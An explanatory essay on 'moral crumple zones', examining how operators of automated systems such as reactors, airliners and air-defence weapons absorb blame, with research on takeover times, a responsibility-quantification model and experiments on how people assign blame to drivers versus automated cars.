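# Moral crumple zones: how operators come to be blamed when automated weapons hand back control

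## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term for a pattern she saw in accidents at a nuclear plant, in the air and on the road. When a system that was mostly automated failed, the press and public blamed whoever was closest to the controls. The problem is sharper with weapons. Armed forces that automate parts of air defence keep a crew at the console to approve or stop the machine's fire. If the weapon shoots down a friendly aircraft, the crew is the obvious one to blame, even if it had only seconds to prevent the shot.

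Elish (2019) sets out the idea in full in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describing how responsibility can be "misattributed to a human actor" who had little control over the system's behaviour. Because the blame must be misattributed, the term does not cover a pilot who had little control and took a small share of the blame. Calling someone a moral crumple zone means claiming that their blame exceeded their control, so each case needs an independent account of what the operator could see, decide and do.

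The metaphor comes from car design. Engineers build the front of a car to fold up in a collision so that the metal takes the force and the driver does not. In Elish's metaphor, the person folds instead, and this protects "the integrity of the technological system". In practice this mostly means the system's reputation. The public goes on believing that the machine is sound, and the people who designed, bought and licensed it face fewer questions.

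In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish explained the idea to a general audience and insisted that it is more than scapegoating. A moral crumple zone can form by accident, without anyone choosing whom to blame, from a regulation that names the pilot as the final authority, a control panel that lacks the one reading that matters, and a news story with a tight deadline. Philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, cases where nobody justly bears responsibility for a harm. Elish explains who tends to be blamed in such cases, but does not try to explain why the gaps arise.

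Much of Elish's argument concerns handback (she calls it the "handoff"), the return of control or a decision from automation to a human operator, usually because the automation has failed or is uncertain. A fallback operator is a person whose task is to step in at that point, like the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Until a handback comes, the operator may be either in the loop or on the loop. If the operator is in the loop, the system acts only with their authorisation. In 2015, for example, Tesla proposed that the car would change lanes only after the driver had signed off with the turn signal. If the operator is on the loop, the system acts by itself unless they stop it, which is roughly the position of a pilot with the autopilot engaged. Elish uses "human in the loop" loosely for both, but the difference matters for blame, because an operator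 on the loop may be blamed for having done nothing, whereas one in the loop has at least approved the action.

### Autopilots in court

The idea grew out of a history of aviation lawsuits. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) compared what newspapers wrote about autopilots with what judges did when aircraft crashed. They started with the first autopilots, which the inventor Lawrence Sperry had in the air by 1913. The newspapers were enthusiastic. In a 1916 headline, the New York Times announced a device that made airships "foolproof". When a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic in 1947 on a programme of punched cards, Time magazine described a crew who mostly had little to do and who played cards and read books.

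Elish and Hwang found that automating flight shifted little legal responsibility from pilots to the people who built the machines. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed after trying to land in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot, who had misused his other instruments and had not switched on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), a passenger aircraft flew into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly turned off the autopilot by touching an unguarded switch. The manufacturer, Bendix, escaped liability because it had warned of accidental operation in its manual. Drivers who blamed cruise control were also held responsible. In 1969, a New Jersey court told a speeding motorist that someone who entrusts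 the car to an automatic device is still driving it. Federal aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft.

The legal record is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests, and Elish and Hwang themselves call the early cases mixed. Airlines were the usual defendants. In one case, a faulty autopilot threw an American Airlines flight into a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger, and a Californian appeal court ruled that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Piper Aircraft, a manufacturer, lost a case in which the plaintiffs had good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. The lawsuits mostly show that liability stayed with whoever operated the aircraft, often a company, and seldom reached the maker of the automation.

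Accident investigations place more of the blame on the individual pilot. Elish and Hwang give the example of a Lockheed Electra that lost both engines shortly after take-off in 1934. Investigators found that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without determining how much fuel it used, and that the fuel gauge had not worked adequately, but they still gave pilot error as the probable cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, crew error caused most accidents involving American carriers between 1978 and 1990, while cockpits became steadily more automated and flying steadily safer. Elish and Hwang called the operator in such a system a "liability sponge" and suggested that pilots are blamed because pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone else.

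In the 2019 paper, Elish applied this idea to the question of whom people blame, setting aside legal liability. She used two disasters that other writers had already described at length.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had been in commercial operation for three months. In this type of reactor, water in one circuit of pipes carries heat from the core to a second circuit, where it makes the steam that drives a turbine. If the first circuit stops removing heat, the core melts.

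According to Elish, whose account follows the published histories, the trouble began at four in the morning, when two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second circuit. The reactor and turbine shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started within seconds. Two faults then made the backup fail. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as intended, but jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The backup water was also blocked, because a worker had left valves on its pipes closed after a routine test two days earlier. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room showed whether those valves were open, and nobody noticed that they were closed.

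The operators now faced a great many alarms and had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off backup pumps that had come on automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

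Strictly, this was not a handback. The operators were on the loop, and they used their power to stop a safety system that was responding correctly. That makes them hard to defend, and Elish accepts "without a doubt" that their actions led to the accident and made it worse. She objects to how narrow the story became. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May, an Associated Press story opened with operators who, unable to follow events inside the reactor, had unintentionally made a small accident into a serious one. The article mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it unusually difficult to control.

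The presidential commission that investigated the accident did describe systemic problems at the plant, and one of its central recommendations was that the industry pay attention to how control rooms present information. But it also stated in its opening pages that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray was still saying in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

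Other people had had much longer to prevent the accident. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved money. The designers had left out the gauge. All of them had, in a sense, more control over the outcome than the shift on duty at four in the morning. It is harder to tell from Elish's evidence whether they largely escaped blame, because she quotes a handful of headlines and remarks but does not count or sample the coverage. Her examples show that the operator-error story existed and lasted, but not how far it displaced other explanations.

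### Air France Flight 447

A much purer case of handback came thirty years later, and Elish in Slate called it the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which computers interpret the pilot's stick commands and move the control surfaces. Under what Airbus calls Normal Law, the computers block any command that would take the aircraft outside the conditions in which it can fly. Under Alternate Law, which applies when the computers lack necessary data, several of these protections disappear and a pilot can stall the aircraft. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot must push the nose down, which feels wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

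On the night of 1 June 2009, Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a valid airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the controls reverted to Alternate Law, so the pilots received control of the aircraft just as they lost automatic protections. One of the two junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled the stick back. The nose rose, and a few seconds later a synthetic voice called out "STALL".

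At that stage of the flight, the wing should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees. It stalls at about 10, and the crew reached 23. One pilot was now pushing forward while the other pulled back, and neither realised it because they couldn't feel each other's movements through the sticks. One minute and seventeen seconds had passed since the handback, and the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover. The senior pilot, who had been out of the cockpit, rejoined the others but could not regain control. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computers rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. After that, each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

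French accident investigators traced the crash to a chain of factors that began with the frozen sensors and included the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and communication, and the crew's responses. Elish found that American news reports led with the pilots and their loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the investigators' report. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that automation had deprived the junior pilots of the practice they needed to take back control, a cause that few news reports mentioned. They had spent most of their hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly, and flying skills decay without use.

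French courts took seventeen years to reach a view close to this one. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019. A chamber of the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and in April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) overturned the acquittal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

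The court's list of the faults it upheld, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), attributes four to Airbus and two to Air France:

- Airbus had not arranged for the cockpit display to show, in the first seconds, a general message explaining where the failure came from.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
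- It had rated the failure of the sensors as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft.
- It had been slow to pass on what it knew to the airlines, and so to their crews.
- Air France had not trained its crews properly for iced-up sensors at high altitude.
- It had made too little of similar incidents that its own crews went through in 2008 and 2009.

The judges expressly rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

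The convictions are not final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026), its statement on the day of the judgment, that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and pointed out that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said it would appeal too. A lawyer for the families would not rule out another full retrial, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters report.

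The judgment supports Elish on the causes of the crash. All six faults concern the information, procedure and training that the companies had or had not given the pilots before the sensors froze. But the judgment is evidence against any strong version of her thesis, in which responsibility stays with the operator permanently, because the court eventually moved responsibility to the manufacturer and the airline, in a ruling of more than 400 pages. The pilots had died in the crash, and what the head of the victims' association called their rehabilitation came only in 2026. The fines equal a few minutes of either company's revenue.

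Elish writes that her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in an American context, and she leaves theories of legal liability to others. A French criminal judgment therefore cannot directly refute her claim. But she also expects these perceptions to influence formal accountability through press accounts and official accident reports, and she suggests that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. The history of Flight 447 fits her expectation rather well in the middle, when the companies could blame the pilots and win, but badly at the end.

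### The Therac-25 and the conditions for blame

Some automated systems fail without producing a moral crumple zone. Elish examines one, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while its screen showed an error implying that it had not. The technician would then give another dose. The New York Times ran a 1986 story with "Computer Mistake" in its headline, and numerous plaintiffs sued the manufacturer, although the technicians could have been blamed for careless typing.

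Elish identifies several differences between this case and the other two, including when the accidents became public and what the operators could know. The overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had already put the fault with the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones, she argues, tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. What the operators could know matters because an operator who sees a warning and responds wrongly is much easier to blame than one who saw nothing. Apart from the complaints of patients in pain, the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was malfunctioning but lacked the information or the authority to fix it. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information,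 on Elish's reading, but the system had left them badly placed to act on it.

The last difference is whether the machine did what its designers intended. The Therac-25 clearly did not. Elish argues that in the other two accidents the system performed as designed, which leaves the human as the only part that seems to have failed. (She adds that the certification of autopilots builds in the same assumption.) Her point is suggestive, but the distinction is less clear than she makes it. A relief valve jammed open at Three Mile Island, and a sensor filled with ice over the Atlantic, so parts of both systems did not perform as designed. The automatic responses to those faults did work as intended. It might be more accurate to say that blame moves to the operator when a defect lies outside the automation, or is hard to see, and the automation then responds as specified.

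The Therac-25 case differs from the other two in timing, in what the operator could see and in the nature of the defect, so no one can tell from these three cases which difference spared the technicians from blame. The conditions are therefore best read as hypotheses. They are still useful for studying weapons, since a friendly fire incident is typically sudden, gets heavy publicity and involves a crew that had a display in front of it.

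### Limited control and limited time

Elish's claim is about limited control, and lack of time is only one of the things that can limit it. In her main cases, the operators did have time to act. The reactor at Three Mile Island went short of cooling for more than sixteen hours. The pilots of Flight 447 had over four minutes, and Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to fix a relatively simple problem. The operators at Three Mile Island mainly lacked information, though Elish also points to a management climate that may have kept them from acting on their doubts. The pilots lacked practice, and a warning discouraged the right response.

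Two quantities help distinguish these cases. The time available runs from the alert to the last moment at which action can still change the outcome. The takeover time is how long a person needs, from the same alert, to understand the situation and act. An operator can't act in time if the takeover time is longer than the time available, either because the time available is too short or because the takeover time is too long. On Flight 447, the crew had a lot of time for an emergency, but they never worked out what was happening. With a clearer display and better training, the same minutes might have been enough, which is in effect what the Paris judges decided.

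In other cases, the operator has so little time that no display or training would help. The claim that the operator had no realistic time to act is narrower, but it is a stronger defence because it does not depend on whether a more skilful crew would have coped. It also takes less argument about managers and designers to show that the operator was not at fault, though showing who was at fault takes just as much. Neither Three Mile Island nor Flight 447 was such a case.

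The idea of a moral crumple zone applies best to military handbacks. Power plant operators can call an engineer, and a pilot at cruising altitude can lose some height while responding. A crew whose radar has labelled an approaching object as a hostile missile has no such margin, because if the label is right, waiting may kill the people the crew is there to protect. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a policy brief, argues that apportioning responsibility may be harder for a decision that a human and a machine made jointly than for a decision to deploy a fully autonomous weapon. It also warns that armed forces can hold the wrong person in the chain accountable. A crew that approved an engagement, or failed to stop one, will always look as though it had a choice, but whether it did depends first on how many seconds a person needs to take over from a machine.

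## How much time does an operator need to take back control?

An operator who takes over from a machine has to notice the alert, rebuild a picture of the situation, decide what to do and do it. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides a driver's takeover in much the same way. At an air defence console, the alert might be a tone that sounds when the system labels a radar track as a missile. The operator looks at the track's speed, height and heading, and checks whether it has answered the radio query used to identify friendly aircraft (identification friend or foe, or IFF). They judge whether the label is right, then authorise the shot, stop it or let it go ahead.

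Most measurements of takeover time come from cars, because carmakers need to know how early to warn a driver that the automation is about to hand back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers get their hands and feet ready in much the same time whatever the situation. Most of the variation in takeover time probably comes from how long drivers take to understand the situation and decide what to do.

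Driving studies usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. But a driver can brake before knowing what is wrong, and it is often sensible to do so to gain time. A full takeover also requires understanding the situation, so the car figures are closer to a minimum.

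### Why monitoring slows people down

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants where automation ran the process in normal conditions and people took over when something went wrong. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a current mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this picture when the alarm sounds, and if they have to act quickly, they must do so with very little information.

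Operators are also out of practice. Bainbridge points out that a skilled operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while an unpractised one has to make a change, wait and see what it does. If the plant then behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was a mistake. Automation tends to hand back control when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.

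Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults. But the alarm can come late, because automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond control. She describes the resulting job as very boring but very responsible. Patriot missile crews have a similar experience when a long, quiet watch ends in "one minute of panic".

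Bainbridge's most awkward point for automated weapons is that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules. Engineers automate a decision because a computer can make it faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge did not think an operator could help at all with failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. The response to those had to be automatic and reliable. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

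People who have been monitoring an automated system are often slow and clumsy when they take back control, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop, and argues that Endsley and Kiris, who wrote about poor out-of-the-loop performance in 1995, mainly meant the information loop. An operator can be in one and out of the other. For example, a crew member whose approval the weapon needs before it can fire is in the control loop, but may know little about the track beyond the label on the screen.

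Experiments mostly support Bainbridge. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, Wickens and Kessel found that people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students act as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one of two converging aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to work out whether they would come too close. In both groups, the automation missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster.

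The participants were students with a couple of hours' training, and the study does not establish what makes one operator better than another. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual. Rising trust in the automation was associated with more successful interventions, whereas an earlier experiment by the same group had linked it to slower ones. The effect of the automation itself is better established. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened recovery from failure. The more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and step in effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes this problem, which researchers call the automation conundrum.

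### Measured takeover times

The broadest set of measurements comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers either received a request to take over or had to respond to an event on the road. The average takeover time, across 520 experimental conditions, was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Where studies compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues found these average differences:

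| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice is encouraging for military crews because they can rehearse, though drivers who repeat a takeover in the same session have a fair idea of what to expect.

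Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. Takeover times throughout the literature are therefore harder to interpret, because they partly measure how rushed the driver was. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

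In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, a newer synthesis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations may have caused both the faster takeovers and the crashes. The findings of the two meta-analyses also differ on basic points. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly in traffic, while Sekadakis and Yannis found the opposite in both cases.

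### The slow tail

An average of under three seconds doesn't show that a ten-second warning is long enough for everyone, because takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people clustered around a fairly quick time and a few taking far longer. Liang and colleagues warn that designers who work from the average will leave the slower drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow people down also tend to spread out their takeover times. The slow drivers are the ones who matter for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

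In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people aged 20 to 52 were asked to take control of a car at 70 mph, both with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017). Nothing dangerous was happening, so the slowest drivers may have felt no need to rush, and 25.7 seconds should not be read as the time a driver needs in an emergency. The range is still wide for such a simple task. In *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017), Stanton says that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

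Experiments commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control, and researchers recommend allowing 5 to 15. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average or typical takeover time from the recommended time in ten of these studies. The drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make their first input, and the recommended times left them another 6 seconds. Researchers who want drivers to take over well, not merely touch the brake, therefore allow more than three times the average takeover time. Much longer warnings can backfire, because drivers may take them for false alarms.

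Cars do not always give that much warning. In real-vehicle tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars alerted the driver to take over about half a second before they left the lane, which is less than the fastest average in the meta-analysis. A driver relying on that warning would almost certainly be too late, however attentive or well trained.

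Data from real traffic also show that the danger can grow after the handover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the two vehicles came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the safety margin was smallest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged. The drivers were generally paying attention. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged.

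Comparable measurements for air defence crews are hard to find. The nearest experiment, in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), asked people to use a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. The results fitted a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object and can therefore handle ten in a round. Above ten, accuracy fell roughly as it would if people had classified the remaining objects at random. The experiment didn't include the time needed to notice a handback and understand the situation. Even without that time, 12 seconds per object is several times as long as drivers take, on average, to first touch the controls.

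*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises another experiment, in which people chose which targets to engage in a simulated command-and-control task. They chose faster with reliable automation. But when the automation failed, their accuracy fell more if it had been highly reliable, and most if it had been recommending decisions rather than just supplying information. People did particularly badly at the first failure. A crew that meets its first serious failure in combat may have the same problem, unless it has seen the automation fail in training.

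### A missile at 27 kilometres

A worked example shows what a slow tail does to an engagement. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon.

A radar picks up an object at 27 km, flying straight towards the battery at 300 metres per second. If it is a missile, it will arrive in 90 seconds. The system needs 15 seconds to establish a track and label it, and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach the target. That leaves 45 seconds to make a decision. A real crew would want to hit the missile some way out, which would leave less time. If the automation spends 30 of the 45 seconds working on the track before it hands over the decision, the operator has 15 seconds left.

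Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that results when the logarithms of the times form a normal bell curve. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their averages better than a normal one. Let the median be 20 seconds and the geometric standard deviation 1.8. About two-thirds of operators then need between 11 and 36 seconds (20 divided by 1.8 and 20 multiplied by 1.8). The share who decide within *t* seconds is

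Φ( ln(*t* / 20) / ln 1.8 )

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For 45 seconds this comes to 92%, and for 15 seconds to 31%.

Suppose the machine has mislabelled a friendly aircraft and will fire unless the operator stops it, and that 80% of timely decisions are right. The operator catches 73% of such errors when the handback is prompt, but only 25% when it is late. An engineer who counted on the crew as a safeguard would be roughly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, even though the crew, training and console are the same.

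The median of 20 seconds is a guess, so it is worth varying:

| Median takeover time | Errors caught with 45 s | Errors caught with 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 80% | 60% |
| 20 s | 73% | 25% |
| 30 s | 60% | 10% |

Better training or a clearer display could plausibly move a crew up a row in the table. Halving the median takeover time from 20 to 10 seconds would help considerably when the system hands back control late, but would make little difference when it does so promptly.

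With a median decision time of 20 seconds, the mean is about 24 seconds, well within the 45 available, but 8% of operators still decide too late. For 99% of them to decide in time, they would need about 78 seconds, which is most of the missile's flight.

Two of the example's assumptions probably overstate how well the operator would perform. The first is that hurried decisions are as accurate as unhurried ones. The second is that the operator's speed is unrelated to the machine's mistakes. A track that the machine gets wrong may well be hard for a person to identify too, so operators may be slowest when they most need to correct the machine.

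The result also depends on what the weapon does if the operator doesn't decide in time. The operator in the example is on the loop, so the weapon fires. With an operator in the loop, it would not fire, which would save the friendly aircraft but let a real missile through.

### How much of the outcome is the operator's?

An operator can have plenty of time and still contribute nothing, if everything they know about the target comes from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. They were interested in causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on the outcome, as distinct from the duties that somebody has assigned to them. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known:

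Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

For a weapon, Z is the outcome (the system engages the object or does not) and Y is the machine's classification (target or not). H is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is calculated as

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is 1 bit if engaging and not engaging are equally likely, and 0 if the outcome is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the machine's classification is known. In Douer and Meyer's model, that remaining uncertainty can only come from the operator, so the ratio of H(Z | Y) to H(Z) gives the operator's share, from 0 to 1.

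If a machine labels half of all objects as targets, an operator who goes against either label one time in ten leaves H(Z | Y) at 0.47 bits and has a share of 47%. An operator who goes against either label one time in a hundred has a share of 8%. One who always follows the label has a share of zero, because the label then determines the outcome.

A rational operator will sometimes make no difference to the outcome. They should overrule the machine only when their own evidence outweighs its classification, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the machine is so much better at telling targets from other objects that the operator's evidence could never justify overruling it, following it is always the best choice. The operator may still have to press the button, and has every right to refuse, but if they choose rationally, the outcomes would be the same without them.

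Douer and Meyer calculated the shares for a simplified autonomous weapon. The operator's share depended mainly on how well the machine could distinguish targets compared with the operator. When the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than triple it was close to zero. When the two were equally good, the share was 40–60% if both were accurate and 60–80% if both were poor, since a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see. The share could also rise to 40–50%, even with a machine three times as sensitive, if the operator weighed a mistaken attack very differently from the designers and so had reason to depart from the machine's advice.

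From this, Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that the person may end up as a moral crumple zone. In a laboratory test, they found that the model was also useful for predicting how people behaved with automated aids of differing quality (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

For weapons, the 2018 model's biggest omission is time. It gives an operator with two seconds the same score as one with two minutes, which is one of its acknowledged limits. It can also give an operator in the loop the same score as one on the loop, although a late decision has opposite results in the two cases. The weapon example assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, but a real operator may trust it too much or too little.

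The measure also does not account for whether the operator's influence improves the outcome. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would score 100%. The score is an average over many engagements, so a low score does not show that the operator had no influence on a particular shot. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added measures for single past events.

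Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the original measure to an Israeli dairy. A sensor tells the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then starts a wash with detergent. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, but when it is wrong, the wash ruins a container of milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Operators estimate that they can correctly judge for themselves whether a container is empty about 90% of the time. So even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is still 99.8%. Following the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, while going to check costs about 750 in lost production. The best policy is therefore always to follow the alert, and by this measure the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

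The researchers then told five of the dairy's employees about a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the person in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer held that person fully responsible.

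## Do people blame the operator more than the machine?

The dairy's managers held an operator fully responsible for following an alert that was almost always right. If Elish is right, the public will do the same. Five employees are too few to test this, but psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people. In most of their experiments, participants rate how much each party is to blame in a short invented story, called a vignette.

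### A driver with no time to take over

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences, 238 of whom passed the attention checks, and gave each one of five stories. In every story, a partly automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and signals its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn has been watching the road attentively. In the other four, Robyn has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or by a wandering mind.

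Participants rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100. They rated the car about 65 points below Robyn, the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points below her. They understood that distraction makes a takeover harder, since they rated a distracted Robyn as less aware and less able to avoid the crash. But these ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they thought she was, and it made no significant difference whether the distraction was deliberate. The estimate rules out a large effect of perceived ability, since even at the upper end of its 99% confidence interval, a driver rated 50 points less able would be rated only about 12 points less responsible.

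This is close to what Elish predicts, though the paper's title overstates it a little. Participants never learned how many seconds Robyn had or how long drivers usually need. Every story also involved an immediate return of control, so the experiment can't show whether people would have blamed Robyn more after ample warning.

Many participants reasoned that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known that it needed supervision. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention or reaction speed held Robyn less responsible. A missile crew did not buy its weapon and usually can't choose to do without it, so the reasoning about choice applies poorly to soldiers. The expectation that a trained operator will stay alert probably applies to them more strongly.

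### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the main driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve, so both are at fault. A human backup in such a car is an operator on the loop.

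Participants rated blame, causal responsibility or both on a 100-point scale. The human received more than the machine in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

| Study | Participants | Format | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma: hit five people or one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
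| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

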